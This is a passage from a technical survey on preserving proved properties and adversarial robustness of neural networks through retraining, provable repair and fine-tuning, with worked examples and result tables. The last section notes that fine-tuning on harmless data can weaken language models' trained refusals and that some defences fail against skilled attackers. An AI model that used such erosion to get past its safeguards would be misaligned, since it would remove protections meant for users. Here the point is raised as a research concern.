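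During training, the method penalizes neuron values that fall outside the ranges stored from the old proof. For each training input inside the property's input set, it checks every neuron's value v against its stored range [l, u]. The penalty is zero if v is inside the range and (v − (l + u)/2)² if it is outside. In the small network, h1 has a stored range of [0, 0.7], so a value of 0.9 gives a penalty of (0.9 − 0.35)² ≈ 0.30. The method multiplies the sum of these penalties by 0.001 and adds the result to the ordinary training error. New data rarely fall inside such small input sets, so the penalty probably acts mostly on the added samples.

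If the network has to learn new labels, the method also adds neurons. The new neurons receive input from the old ones but send none back, and a second penalty discourages changes to the old weights. The old certificate has no ranges for the new labels' scores, so only a new verification can show that the network won't pick one of them.

### When the certificate breaks

Neither the samples nor the penalties guarantee anything. After training, the method checks each certificate layer by layer. If a check fails, DeepPoly verifies the property again on the new network, and a successful proof supplies a new certificate. If that fails too, the method changes biases. For a neuron with weighted sum w·h + b and stored range [l, u], the new bias has to satisfy

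l − min(w·h) ≤ b ≤ u − max(w·h),

where the minimum and maximum run over the stored ranges of the previous layer. The method picks the midpoint.

For example, the network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x in [−0.5, 0.5], has stored ranges of [0, 0.5] for the hidden neurons and [0.5, 1.5] for y. If retraining changes both output weights to −1.1 and the output bias to 0.5, then x = 0.5 gives y = −0.05. To keep y in its stored range, the bias would have to be at least 1.6 and at most 1.5, which is impossible. But the property only requires y ≥ 0, so the lower end of the range can drop to 0. Any bias from 1.1 to 1.5 then works, and the method chooses 1.3, which gives y ≥ 0.2.

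Pham and Sun find this slack with Craig interpolation, a technique from program verification. A solver looks for a condition that follows from the stored ranges and still implies the property. One of their ACAS Xu networks must never give the advice "no conflict", its first output. The solver found that the third score only had to exceed the first by 0.288. Raising the third score's upper limit or lowering the first score's lower limit can't break this condition, so the method extended each limit by its own size. It then found workable biases, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. Wider ranges allow larger shifts in the biases, and accuracy dropped quickly as Pham and Sun widened the ranges further.

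DeepPoly uses relations between neurons that the stored ranges leave out, so the layer check can fail even on the old network. In the ACAS Xu example, the stored range for the second score was 0.9 wide, but the ranges one layer earlier allowed it to vary by about 4.0.

### Properties kept and accuracy

Pham and Sun tested 45 networks: 42 for ACAS Xu and one each for classifying digits, photographs and incomes. The ACAS Xu networks were retrained on situations that call for the opposite of the advice required by the proved property. The digit and photograph classifiers first learned five classes and then the other five. Their properties were local robustness for 25 images. The income classifier had to ignore gender when classifying ten people. Each cell shows the number of properties that held after retraining, followed by accuracy.

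| Data | Plain retraining | Added samples only | 20% of old data | Full method | Full method, 20% of old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 37 of 42, 89.3% | 41, 89.5% | 42, 90.8% | 42, 89.4% | 42, 90.7% |
| Digits | 0 of 25, 46.9% | 25, 75.3% | 23, 93.0% | 25, 74.7% | 25, 93.2% |
| Photographs | 0 of 25, 37.0% | 25, 29.6% | 4, 46.8% | 25, 33.0% | 25, 39.8% |
| Incomes | 10 of 10, 81.9% | 10, 83.5% | 10, 84.1% | 10, 82.6% | 10, 84.1% |

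The full method preserved every property and the added samples alone preserved all but one, so the stored ranges changed the verdict for only one aircraft network, the one that needed new biases. The method added little training time, with the photograph classifier taking 7 minutes 57 seconds instead of 7 minutes 26 seconds. The verification step limits the size of network the method can handle, and the largest network tested had 4,582 neurons.

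Preserving the certified properties doesn't preserve the network's accuracy on other inputs. In a longer test, a digit classifier learned two digits at a time over five rounds, with certificates only for images of 0 and 1. All 25 certificates survived, but the final network recognised only 64.4% of zeros, 78.1% of ones and none of the digits from 2 to 7, compared with more than 95% of the newest digits, 8 and 9. Adding 20% of the old data to the training raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 89.5%.

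Later work often combines training with stronger limits on the update. *SHIELD* (2025) trains with interval bounds, uses a second network to generate the weights for each task, and adds a penalty that keeps the weights for earlier tasks close to their old values. It proves that an example keeps its certified robustness if the update meets a given condition. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the weight regions of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues to networks that learn to choose actions by trial and error, and projects each update back into the region.

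A property can also be built into a layer. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) describes a layer that is monotone for every permitted weight value, meaning that a change moves its output in a known direction. Training can't break this property, but the guarantee doesn't cover properties that weren't built in.

### Posing a weight change as a linear program

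Repair methods start from a property that the network violates and look for a small weight change that makes the property hold. This is hard because a weight controls both the size of a neuron's output and which inputs activate the neuron. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates these roles by making two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are active. The other computes the output, and the repair changes one of its layers.

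For any fixed input, the output is now a linear function of the weight changes. The places where neurons switch on or off don't move, so the network is still linear on the same pieces of the input space. On each piece, a linear condition holds everywhere if it holds at the corners, so a requirement on infinitely many inputs becomes a finite list of linear inequalities. A standard solver then finds the smallest weight change that satisfies them.

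In the small network, widen the input range to [−1, 2], where x = 2 gives y = −0.5. The linear pieces have their ends at −1, 0 and 2. If neuron 1's input weight changes by a and neuron 2's by c, the requirement y ≥ 0 becomes:

- at x = −1: 0.5 + c ≥ 0
- at x = 0: 1.5 ≥ 0
- at x = 2: −0.5 − 2a ≥ 0

The smallest solution is a = −0.25 and c = 0, which lowers neuron 1's weight to 0.75.

This repair also works in an ordinary network, but some others don't. For example, lowering neuron 1's bias by 0.5 would satisfy the same inequalities, but the second copy would then output x − 0.5 for every positive x. That is negative when x is below 0.5, and a ReLU can't output negative values. The repaired network therefore has to keep both copies.

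Tao, Nawas and colleagues avoid the second copy in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Their tool, APRNN, adds inequalities that force each neuron to be active at all corners of a region or inactive at all of them. The network is then linear on the region, so checking the corners is enough. The tool has to list these corners, which is easy for a box with five inputs (32 corners) but impossible for a box around a 784-pixel image (2⁷⁸⁴ corners).

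In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) instead put bounds on the neurons into the linear program. Their tool, PREPARED, makes each bound an unknown that depends on the new weights. For x in [−1, 2] and a neuron ReLU(wx), an upper bound u must satisfy u ≥ −w, u ≥ 2w and u ≥ 0, which are all linear in w. In later layers, the bounds on the inputs are also unknown, and multiplying them by unknown weights would make the constraints nonlinear, so PREPARED changes only the biases there.

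The bounds can make the edit larger than necessary. Under PREPARED's interval rules, both hidden neurons in the small network can reach their maximum at once. Minimizing the total change then lowers neuron 1's weight to 0.25, although the network would also satisfy the property with a weight of 0.75.

These methods accept only edits they can prove valid with linear inequalities, so they can miss a valid repair. The exact problem is probably harder than verification, because it requires finding weights that work for every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places it in a higher complexity class, but only conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class. It also notes that repair tools usually find real-valued weights and then round them, so the rounded network needs its own check.

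### Whether earlier guarantees survive the edit

A repair guarantees only the properties in its linear program. Minimizing the weight change makes damage elsewhere less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair an ACAS Xu network that violated some of its five safety properties. APRNN took 56 seconds to fix 24 boxes of inputs, and it also fixed all 169,625 known violations outside those boxes. But the repaired network violated the properties at about 1.7 million (0.60%) of the roughly 284 million points where the old network had met them.

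They then added the missing requirements by dividing the whole input space covered by the five properties into 27,600 pieces and requiring the properties to hold on every piece. This repair took 102 seconds, and the resulting network provably satisfies all five. For this small network, keeping the earlier guarantees took less than a minute of extra computing time.

PREPARED gives similar evidence on more networks. In each of the 423 test cases with a single violated property, it fixed that property within 45 seconds. When the edit also had to preserve every property the network already satisfied, it succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The benchmarks included no data for measuring accuracy, so these figures don't measure how the edits affected the networks' ordinary performance.

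Another experiment shows how much robustness and accuracy can be lost when an edit doesn't include the old guarantees. Tao and Thakur edited a photograph classifier with 17.2 million parameters to make it provably robust on 50 foggy images it had misclassified. The edit took 88 seconds and succeeded on all 50. But on the ordinary test set, the share of images with proved robustness fell from 75.77% to 71.45%, and accuracy fell from 79.24% to 75.25%.

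When editing a language classifier, Tao and Thakur included the old guarantees from the start. Of 66 sentences, 60 were already provably robust to small changes in their numerical representation. The edit made all 66 provably robust and lowered accuracy from 84.07% to 83.52%. After ordinary fine-tuning towards the same goal, only 52 were provably robust. Tao and Thakur have since extended provable editing to a network's gradients in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), with tests on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

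Repair can also leave most of the network's function unchanged. Fu (2024), in *Neural network editing*, argues that changing weights can alter behaviour everywhere, and proposes changing the function only near the faulty inputs. Tao and colleagues tested REASSURE, a tool that does this by adding a small network for each faulty linear piece. The repairs did not reduce accuracy on ordinary digits, but repairing 500 pieces increased one network from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million, after which classifying one image took a minute.

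The ranges stored in a certificate could serve as constraints on such edits. If each layer's input ranges are fixed in advance, keeping a neuron within its own range is a linear constraint on its weights, as it is for the first editable layer in PREPARED. Every layer could then change at once, as long as each neuron stayed within its stored range. None of the experiments described here test this combination.

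### Three proposals for reusing certificates

*Proof Certificates for Neural Network Retraining*, by Kern and Teuber, outlines a student project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on certificates made of multipliers, like those that Isac and colleagues store at each leaf. It proposes repairing the certificate after retraining, reusing the parts that still work, or regularizing training so that the whole certificate stays valid. It reports no results.

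Its example has three variables that can't be negative:

2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4x₃ = 5

−x₁ − 2x₂ + 5x₃ = −6.

Adding the equations gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = −1, which is impossible. The certificate is the pair of multipliers (1, 1).

Suppose retraining changes the first coefficient from 2 to 0.9. The sum becomes −0.1x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = −1, which a large x₁ can satisfy, so the old certificate fails. But the multipliers (1.15, 1) give 0.035x₁ + 1.45x₂ + 0.4x₃ = −0.25, which is again impossible. Repairing the certificate means solving a linear program to find new multipliers.

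To reuse parts of a proof, a verifier would search only under the leaves whose contradictions fail, much as DeepInc does. Regularization would instead make training less likely to lower the coefficient below 1, where the old multipliers stop working. Pham and Sun's penalty applies the same idea to ranges instead of multipliers.

### What the constraint costs in learning

The main objection to all these methods is that a constraint that preserves old behaviour may block the change the update was meant to make. In the small network, retraining had lowered the output bias to 0.5, perhaps because lower outputs fit the new data better. Resetting it to 1.3 restores the property but raises every output by 0.8.

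Pham and Sun's measurements give only a partial answer. With some old data available, the full method was almost as accurate as ordinary retraining on the same data in the aircraft, digit and income tests. The difference in the five-round digit test was 0.6 percentage points. Even without old data, the certificates didn't prevent the network from learning the newest digits.

The results were different for photographs, where the full method reduced accuracy from 46.8% to 39.8% after one update, and from 45.8% to 33.8% at the end of the five-round test. Pham and Sun attribute the drops mainly to the penalty. However, all 25 properties held after the five rounds, compared with eight under ordinary retraining.

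These results come from tests with at most 25 properties per network, each covering tiny changes to one image or a small part of the input space. More properties, or properties covering larger regions, would leave the network less freedom to fit new data. If the new data require a different label inside a certified input set, no weights can satisfy both, and the developer has to give up the property or the new label. If accuracy falls too far or the method can't restore a certificate, Pham and Sun recommend training a new network from scratch.

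## Whether a robust pretrained model stays robust after fine-tuning

Developers usually build a large image classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained model on their own data instead of training one from scratch. Some published models resist small malicious changes to the pixels, and developers who start from one would like the fine-tuned version to resist them too. Pham and Sun's method could enforce this for chosen inputs, but only in networks small enough to verify. For larger models, nearly all the evidence on whether robustness survives fine-tuning comes from testing them with attacks.

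### Measured and certified robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attack has changed them within a set limit. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the pixels in small steps that increase the model's error and pulls back any pixel that exceeds the limit. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is usually harder to resist.

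Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful attack within the limit. As *CertViT* (2023) explains, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that are truly robust, and accuracy under PGD is an upper bound.

Accuracy under a single attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy and can overstate it. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) added five hidden layers to an image classifier that had not been trained for robustness. Its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 0% to 6.61%, but a different attack brought it back to 0%, because the extra layers had only made PGD less effective.

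### A new last layer on frozen features

When developers train only the last layer, the frozen layers before it turn an input x into a list of features g(x), and the last layer gives each label j the score W_j · g(x), where W_j is its list of weights for that label. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that the predicted label y can't change as long as the features move by less than

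(score of y − score of j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

for every other label j.

This gives a certificate if the frozen layers have a known Lipschitz bound K, so that moving the input by a distance r moves the features by at most K × r. The gap between the scores of y and j then shrinks by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ × K × r, and the label stays the same within the radius

R = smallest value over all j of (score of y − score of j) / (K × ‖W_y − W_j‖).

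Suppose K is 2 and the frozen layers turn an image into the features (1, 0.5). The old last layer has weights (3, 1) for one label and (0, −3) for the other, so the scores are 3.5 and −1.5 and the gap is 5. The weights differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the radius is 5 / (2 × 5) = 0.5. A developer then trains a new last layer for a different task, with weights (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). The scores are now 0.6 and 0.4, the gap is 0.2, and the weights differ by (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The new radius is 0.2 / (2 × 1) = 0.1.

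The second certificate took one ordinary run of the network and a little arithmetic, because K depends only on the frozen layers. K therefore works for any new last layer, even one with new labels, whereas IVAN's last-layer theorem covers only small changes to the original last layer.

It is hard to find a small enough K. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), some networks are designed so that the exact constant is known, but computing it for standard pretrained classifiers is intractable. The paper instead estimates it near each input, and its certificates for those classifiers hold only if the estimate is at least as large as the true value. A proved bound avoids this condition but can be far too large to be useful, as it was for Newhouse and colleagues' ordinarily trained image classifier.

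K must also be defined using the same distance measure as the specification. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each can change by up to 4/255, the image can move a Euclidean distance of about 6.1, so even a radius of 0.5 would not cover the change.

Nern and colleagues tested their condition by using an attack, rather than a Lipschitz bound, to estimate how far the features could move. They took a robust model pretrained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained a new last layer to classify CIFAR-10. The resulting classifier resisted attacks of size 8/255 on 42.2% of test images, but only 13.4% met the condition. (An appendix gives 11.3% for what appears to be the same test.) The classifier resisted the attack on every image that met the condition. However, these results are not certificates, because an attack can miss the largest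 possible change in the features.

### Retraining more than the last layer

Shafahi and colleagues tested how many layers a developer can retrain before robustness disappears. They started with classifiers trained on attacked images, reset the last few of each classifier's 17 blocks of layers, and retrained those blocks on ordinary images. Retraining only the last block slightly raised robust accuracy, but retraining more blocks eventually caused a sudden drop.

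They then froze the features of a robust CIFAR-100 classifier and trained a new last layer on CIFAR-10. The original classifier had an accuracy of 59.87% on ordinary CIFAR-100 images and 22.76% under a PGD-20 attack at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier reached 72.05% and 17.70%. Most of the measured robustness survived, although the training used no attacked CIFAR-10 images. But a network trained directly on attacked CIFAR-10 images reached 87.25% and 45.84%, so freezing the features kept the new classifier well below that on both measures.

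To improve accuracy, they let all the weights change but penalized the distance between the new and old networks' features on each training image. The strength of the penalty is set by λ.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, λ = 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| All weights, λ = 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| All weights, λ = 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
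| All weights, λ = 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Last layer only | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With almost no penalty, fine-tuning removed nearly all the measured robustness. With λ = 0.005, the network was about as robust as the frozen one and 7 percentage points more accurate, though only the network in the last row was also trained on randomly altered copies of the training images. Like Pham and Sun's penalty on neuron values, this one provides no guarantee, and it applies only to training images.

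*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives theoretical support for the result for frozen layers. Under a simplified model of the data, it proves that a last layer trained on ordinary examples inherits robustness from suitable adversarial pretraining but not from ordinary pretraining.

### Vision transformers and low-rank adapters

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares six kinds of fine-tuning on two image transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. Both models were pretrained on ImageNet to resist attacks of up to 4/255. The researchers fine-tuned each model on ordinary images and, separately, on attacked ones, then measured accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. The table gives results for Swin-B on CIFAR-10 and on Caltech256, a collection of larger photographs. Each cell shows accuracy on ordinary images, then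 robust accuracy.

| Data | Weights trained | Fine-tuned on ordinary images | Fine-tuned on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | all | 98.66%, 0.92% | 93.02%, 59.12% |
| | LoRA | 98.49%, 13.51% | 90.02%, 56.88% |
| | last layer | 90.33%, 21.91% | 84.16%, 37.30% |
| Caltech256 | all | 87.89%, 0.16% | 77.35%, 49.13% |
| | LoRA | 87.24%, 1.49% | 77.02%, 50.25% |
| | last layer | 85.01%, 47.10% | 81.79%, 54.47% |

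Fine-tuning all the weights on ordinary images left Swin-B with almost no measured robustness. LoRA, which adds a low-rank change to some of the frozen weight matrices, preserved little more on Caltech256. Only last-layer training kept a large share of the robustness. ViT-B behaved similarly, with 6.41% robust accuracy on Caltech256 after full fine-tuning and 32.72% after last-layer training.

Training on attacked images raised robust accuracy for every method, but the size of the gain depended on which weights were trainable. It accounted for nearly all of Swin-B's 49.13% robust accuracy on Caltech256 when all weights were trainable. When only the last layer was trainable, it raised robust accuracy from 47.10% to 54.47%.

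Even so, the starting model mattered when all the weights could change. Full fine-tuning on attacked Caltech256 images reached 34.77% robust accuracy from an ordinary pretrained Swin-B, compared with 49.13% from a robust one. LoRA starting from the ordinary model had an accuracy below 1% even on unattacked images. A robust pretrained model can therefore be a better starting point for new robust training, even though ordinary fine-tuning would erase its robustness.

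Hua and colleagues made better use of this advantage by first training only the last layer on attacked images and then continuing with the other weights. When they fully fine-tuned Swin-B, this raised average robust accuracy over five datasets from 40.04% to 46.25%, and accuracy on ordinary images from 76.28% to 84.01%.

### Models without robust pretraining

Many widely used models have little measured robustness to preserve, so fine-tuning has to create it. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, can classify images it was never trained to label. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that under a PGD-10 attack at 4/255, CLIP's accuracy fell from 65.43% to 0% on flower photographs and from 52.07% to 0% on cars.

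*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) does this by continuing CLIP's original style of training on attacked images and their captions. At a much weaker attack strength of 1/255, the resulting model averaged 35.61% robust accuracy across several datasets and attacks. Adding penalties on changes to the features and scores raised this to 38.39%.

LoRA gives less consistent results. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) found that CLIP's robust accuracy often stayed below 30% after LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary images. Simply adding PGD-attacked images could make training unstable and ruin accuracy on ordinary images too, so the paper uses a curriculum that changes the attacks during training.

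*Lorica* (2025) reports that a LoRA variant trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images was about as robust as a fully fine-tuned model, with up to 31.2% less training time and 0.4% of the trainable parameters. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) found that LoRA was less robust than full fine-tuning, and that the gap grew on more complex datasets. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of dataset explains much of this disagreement. Starting from an ordinary ViT-B, LoRA reached 47.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and full fine-tuning reached 50.45%, but on Caltech256 they reached 1.07% and 25.91%.

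The sparse method freezes more than 95% of the weights and trains the rest directly. In one comparison, it kept 18.01% accuracy under PGD-20, more than 11 points above the LoRA methods, and 14.34% under AutoAttack, more than 9 points above them. Full fine-tuning on attacked images raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0% to between 22.58% and 25.14%, depending on the attack, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 86.10% to 64.14%.

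A developer can also leave the pretrained model unchanged. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) trains a separate network to process each input before the pretrained model receives it. The paper reports better robustness on new tasks, again without a proof.

Measured robustness can also change during fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked 231 models, including LoRA versions, that all started from ordinary pretraining. On Caltech256, robust accuracy under PGD-15 at 1/255 rose to about 25% after about 400 training steps, then fell to about 10% by the end. Accuracy on ordinary images reached about 90% within 1,000 steps, so a developer who monitored only that measure would miss the decline in robustness.

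### Predicting the robustness of a fine-tuned model

A pretrained model's robustness is a useful guide when its features stay frozen and the new images resemble the old ones, but a poor one after full fine-tuning. Nern and colleagues compared the two cases using a sensitivity score, the average distance an attack can move the pretrained features. The score requires images from the new task but no labels. They attacked the CIFAR-100 model at 8/255 and the ImageNet model at 1/255, and fine-tuned both on ordinary images.

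| Robust pretraining | New task | Sensitivity before fine-tuning | Robust accuracy, last layer only | Robust accuracy, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 3.9% |
| | Clothing | 2.11 | 56.2% | 40.0% |
| | Landscapes | 1.05 | 56.8% | 7.5% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| | Clothing | 53.2 | 0% | 63.5% |
| | Landscapes | 2.75 | 85.3% | 85.8% |

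The ImageNet model's sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet and also low on landscapes, but it was far higher on CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures, which are small images enlarged to fit the model. This weakness remained when only the last layer was replaced. Full fine-tuning reduced the sensitivity on clothing from 53.2 to 9.0 and made the classifier much more robust, but it had the opposite effect on the CIFAR-100 model. Nern and colleagues found no correlation between the results of replacing the last layer and those of full fine-tuning.

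Hua and colleagues found another predictor of how robust a model is after last-layer training. When training the last layer on ordinary images came close to full fine-tuning in accuracy, training it on attacked images tended to come close in robustness. The correlation was 0.896, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the data points share models. They trained 51 models and compared each last-layer model with every fully fine-tuned one on the same dataset.

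Inherited robustness may also be limited to the size of attack used in pretraining. Swin-B was pretrained against attacks of up to 4/255. When only its last layer was then trained on photographs of dog breeds, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 73.5%, the best of the six methods, compared with 42.5% for full fine-tuning. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 30.9%, fifth of the six. All six methods had trained on images attacked at 8/255, but the others could adapt more of the network to them.

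Weaknesses can also pass from a pretrained model to the models fine-tuned from it. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks on 352 classifiers fine-tuned from 21 families of public models. Knowing the pretrained weights helped an attacker as much as knowing everything else about how the developer had built the classifier. An attacker who can download the pretrained model can therefore use it to attack the fine-tuned classifier.

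None of these measures predicts whether a particular image will stay robust. The overall percentage can stay similar even when many individual images lose robustness, as with the model replacements that Angioni and colleagues studied.

### Certified Robustness Transfer

A network can also gain robustness from another through its training targets, without sharing weights. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) uses this to train networks for randomized smoothing, which certifies a radius by counting the labels that a classifier gives to noisy copies of an image. Specialized training makes these labels more consistent, but for one network, three such methods took about 5, 21 and 46 times as long as ordinary training.

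Their method, Certified Robustness Transfer, needs this training only for the first network, the teacher. The new network, the student, starts from random weights and can have a different architecture. During training, both networks receive the same noisy images, and the student learns to match the teacher's probability for each label. If the teacher gives the correct label an average probability of 0.90 under noise and the student's average is at most 0.03 lower, the student's average is at least 0.87. A higher probability usually means a larger certified radius.

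Vaishnavi and colleagues trained three students on CIFAR-10 with one teacher and compared them with the same architectures trained by SmoothMix, the fastest of the three specialized methods. They certified robustness using smoothing rather than measuring it with attacks.

| Architecture | Average radius, SmoothMix | Average radius, student | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5, SmoothMix | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5, student |
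|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 0.516 | 0.558 | 53.78% | 58.31% |
| DLA | 0.551 | 0.554 | 57.69% | 58.26% |
| RegNetX | 0.538 | 0.564 | 56.36% | 59.36% |

The students trained about eight times as fast on average and had slightly larger certified radii. A student can also serve as the teacher for the next network, so a developer who regularly changes architecture needs the slow training only once.

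However, this method trains the student to copy the teacher's behaviour and doesn't reuse the teacher's proof. The certified radius depends on the student's own labels for noisy copies of each test image, and matching the teacher closely on training images doesn't determine those labels. The developer therefore has to repeat the sampling for every student. Vaishnavi and colleagues certify each student separately, but Ugare and colleagues' incremental smoothing might reduce the sampling, since it relies on the two networks agreeing and the student's training encourages this.

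*Certifying Adapters* (2024) saves training time by adding small trainable parts to a pretrained feature extractor, so that smoothing can certify the resulting classifier without training a smoothed classifier from scratch. These certificates also depend on the adapted network's own predictions.

### Refusals in language models

Language models can lose trained behaviour in a similar way. Developers train many of them to refuse harmful requests, and further training on harmless data can weaken these refusals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning quickly weakened many safeguards, even when users meant no harm. They add that some defences against this loss have failed against more sophisticated attackers.

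Fine-tuning invalidates no formal proof in these cases, because nobody had proved that the original models would refuse. Developers test refusals with sample requests, so their evidence resembles robust accuracy rather than certified accuracy. A proof would need a specification, and there is no agreed formal definition of a harmful answer.
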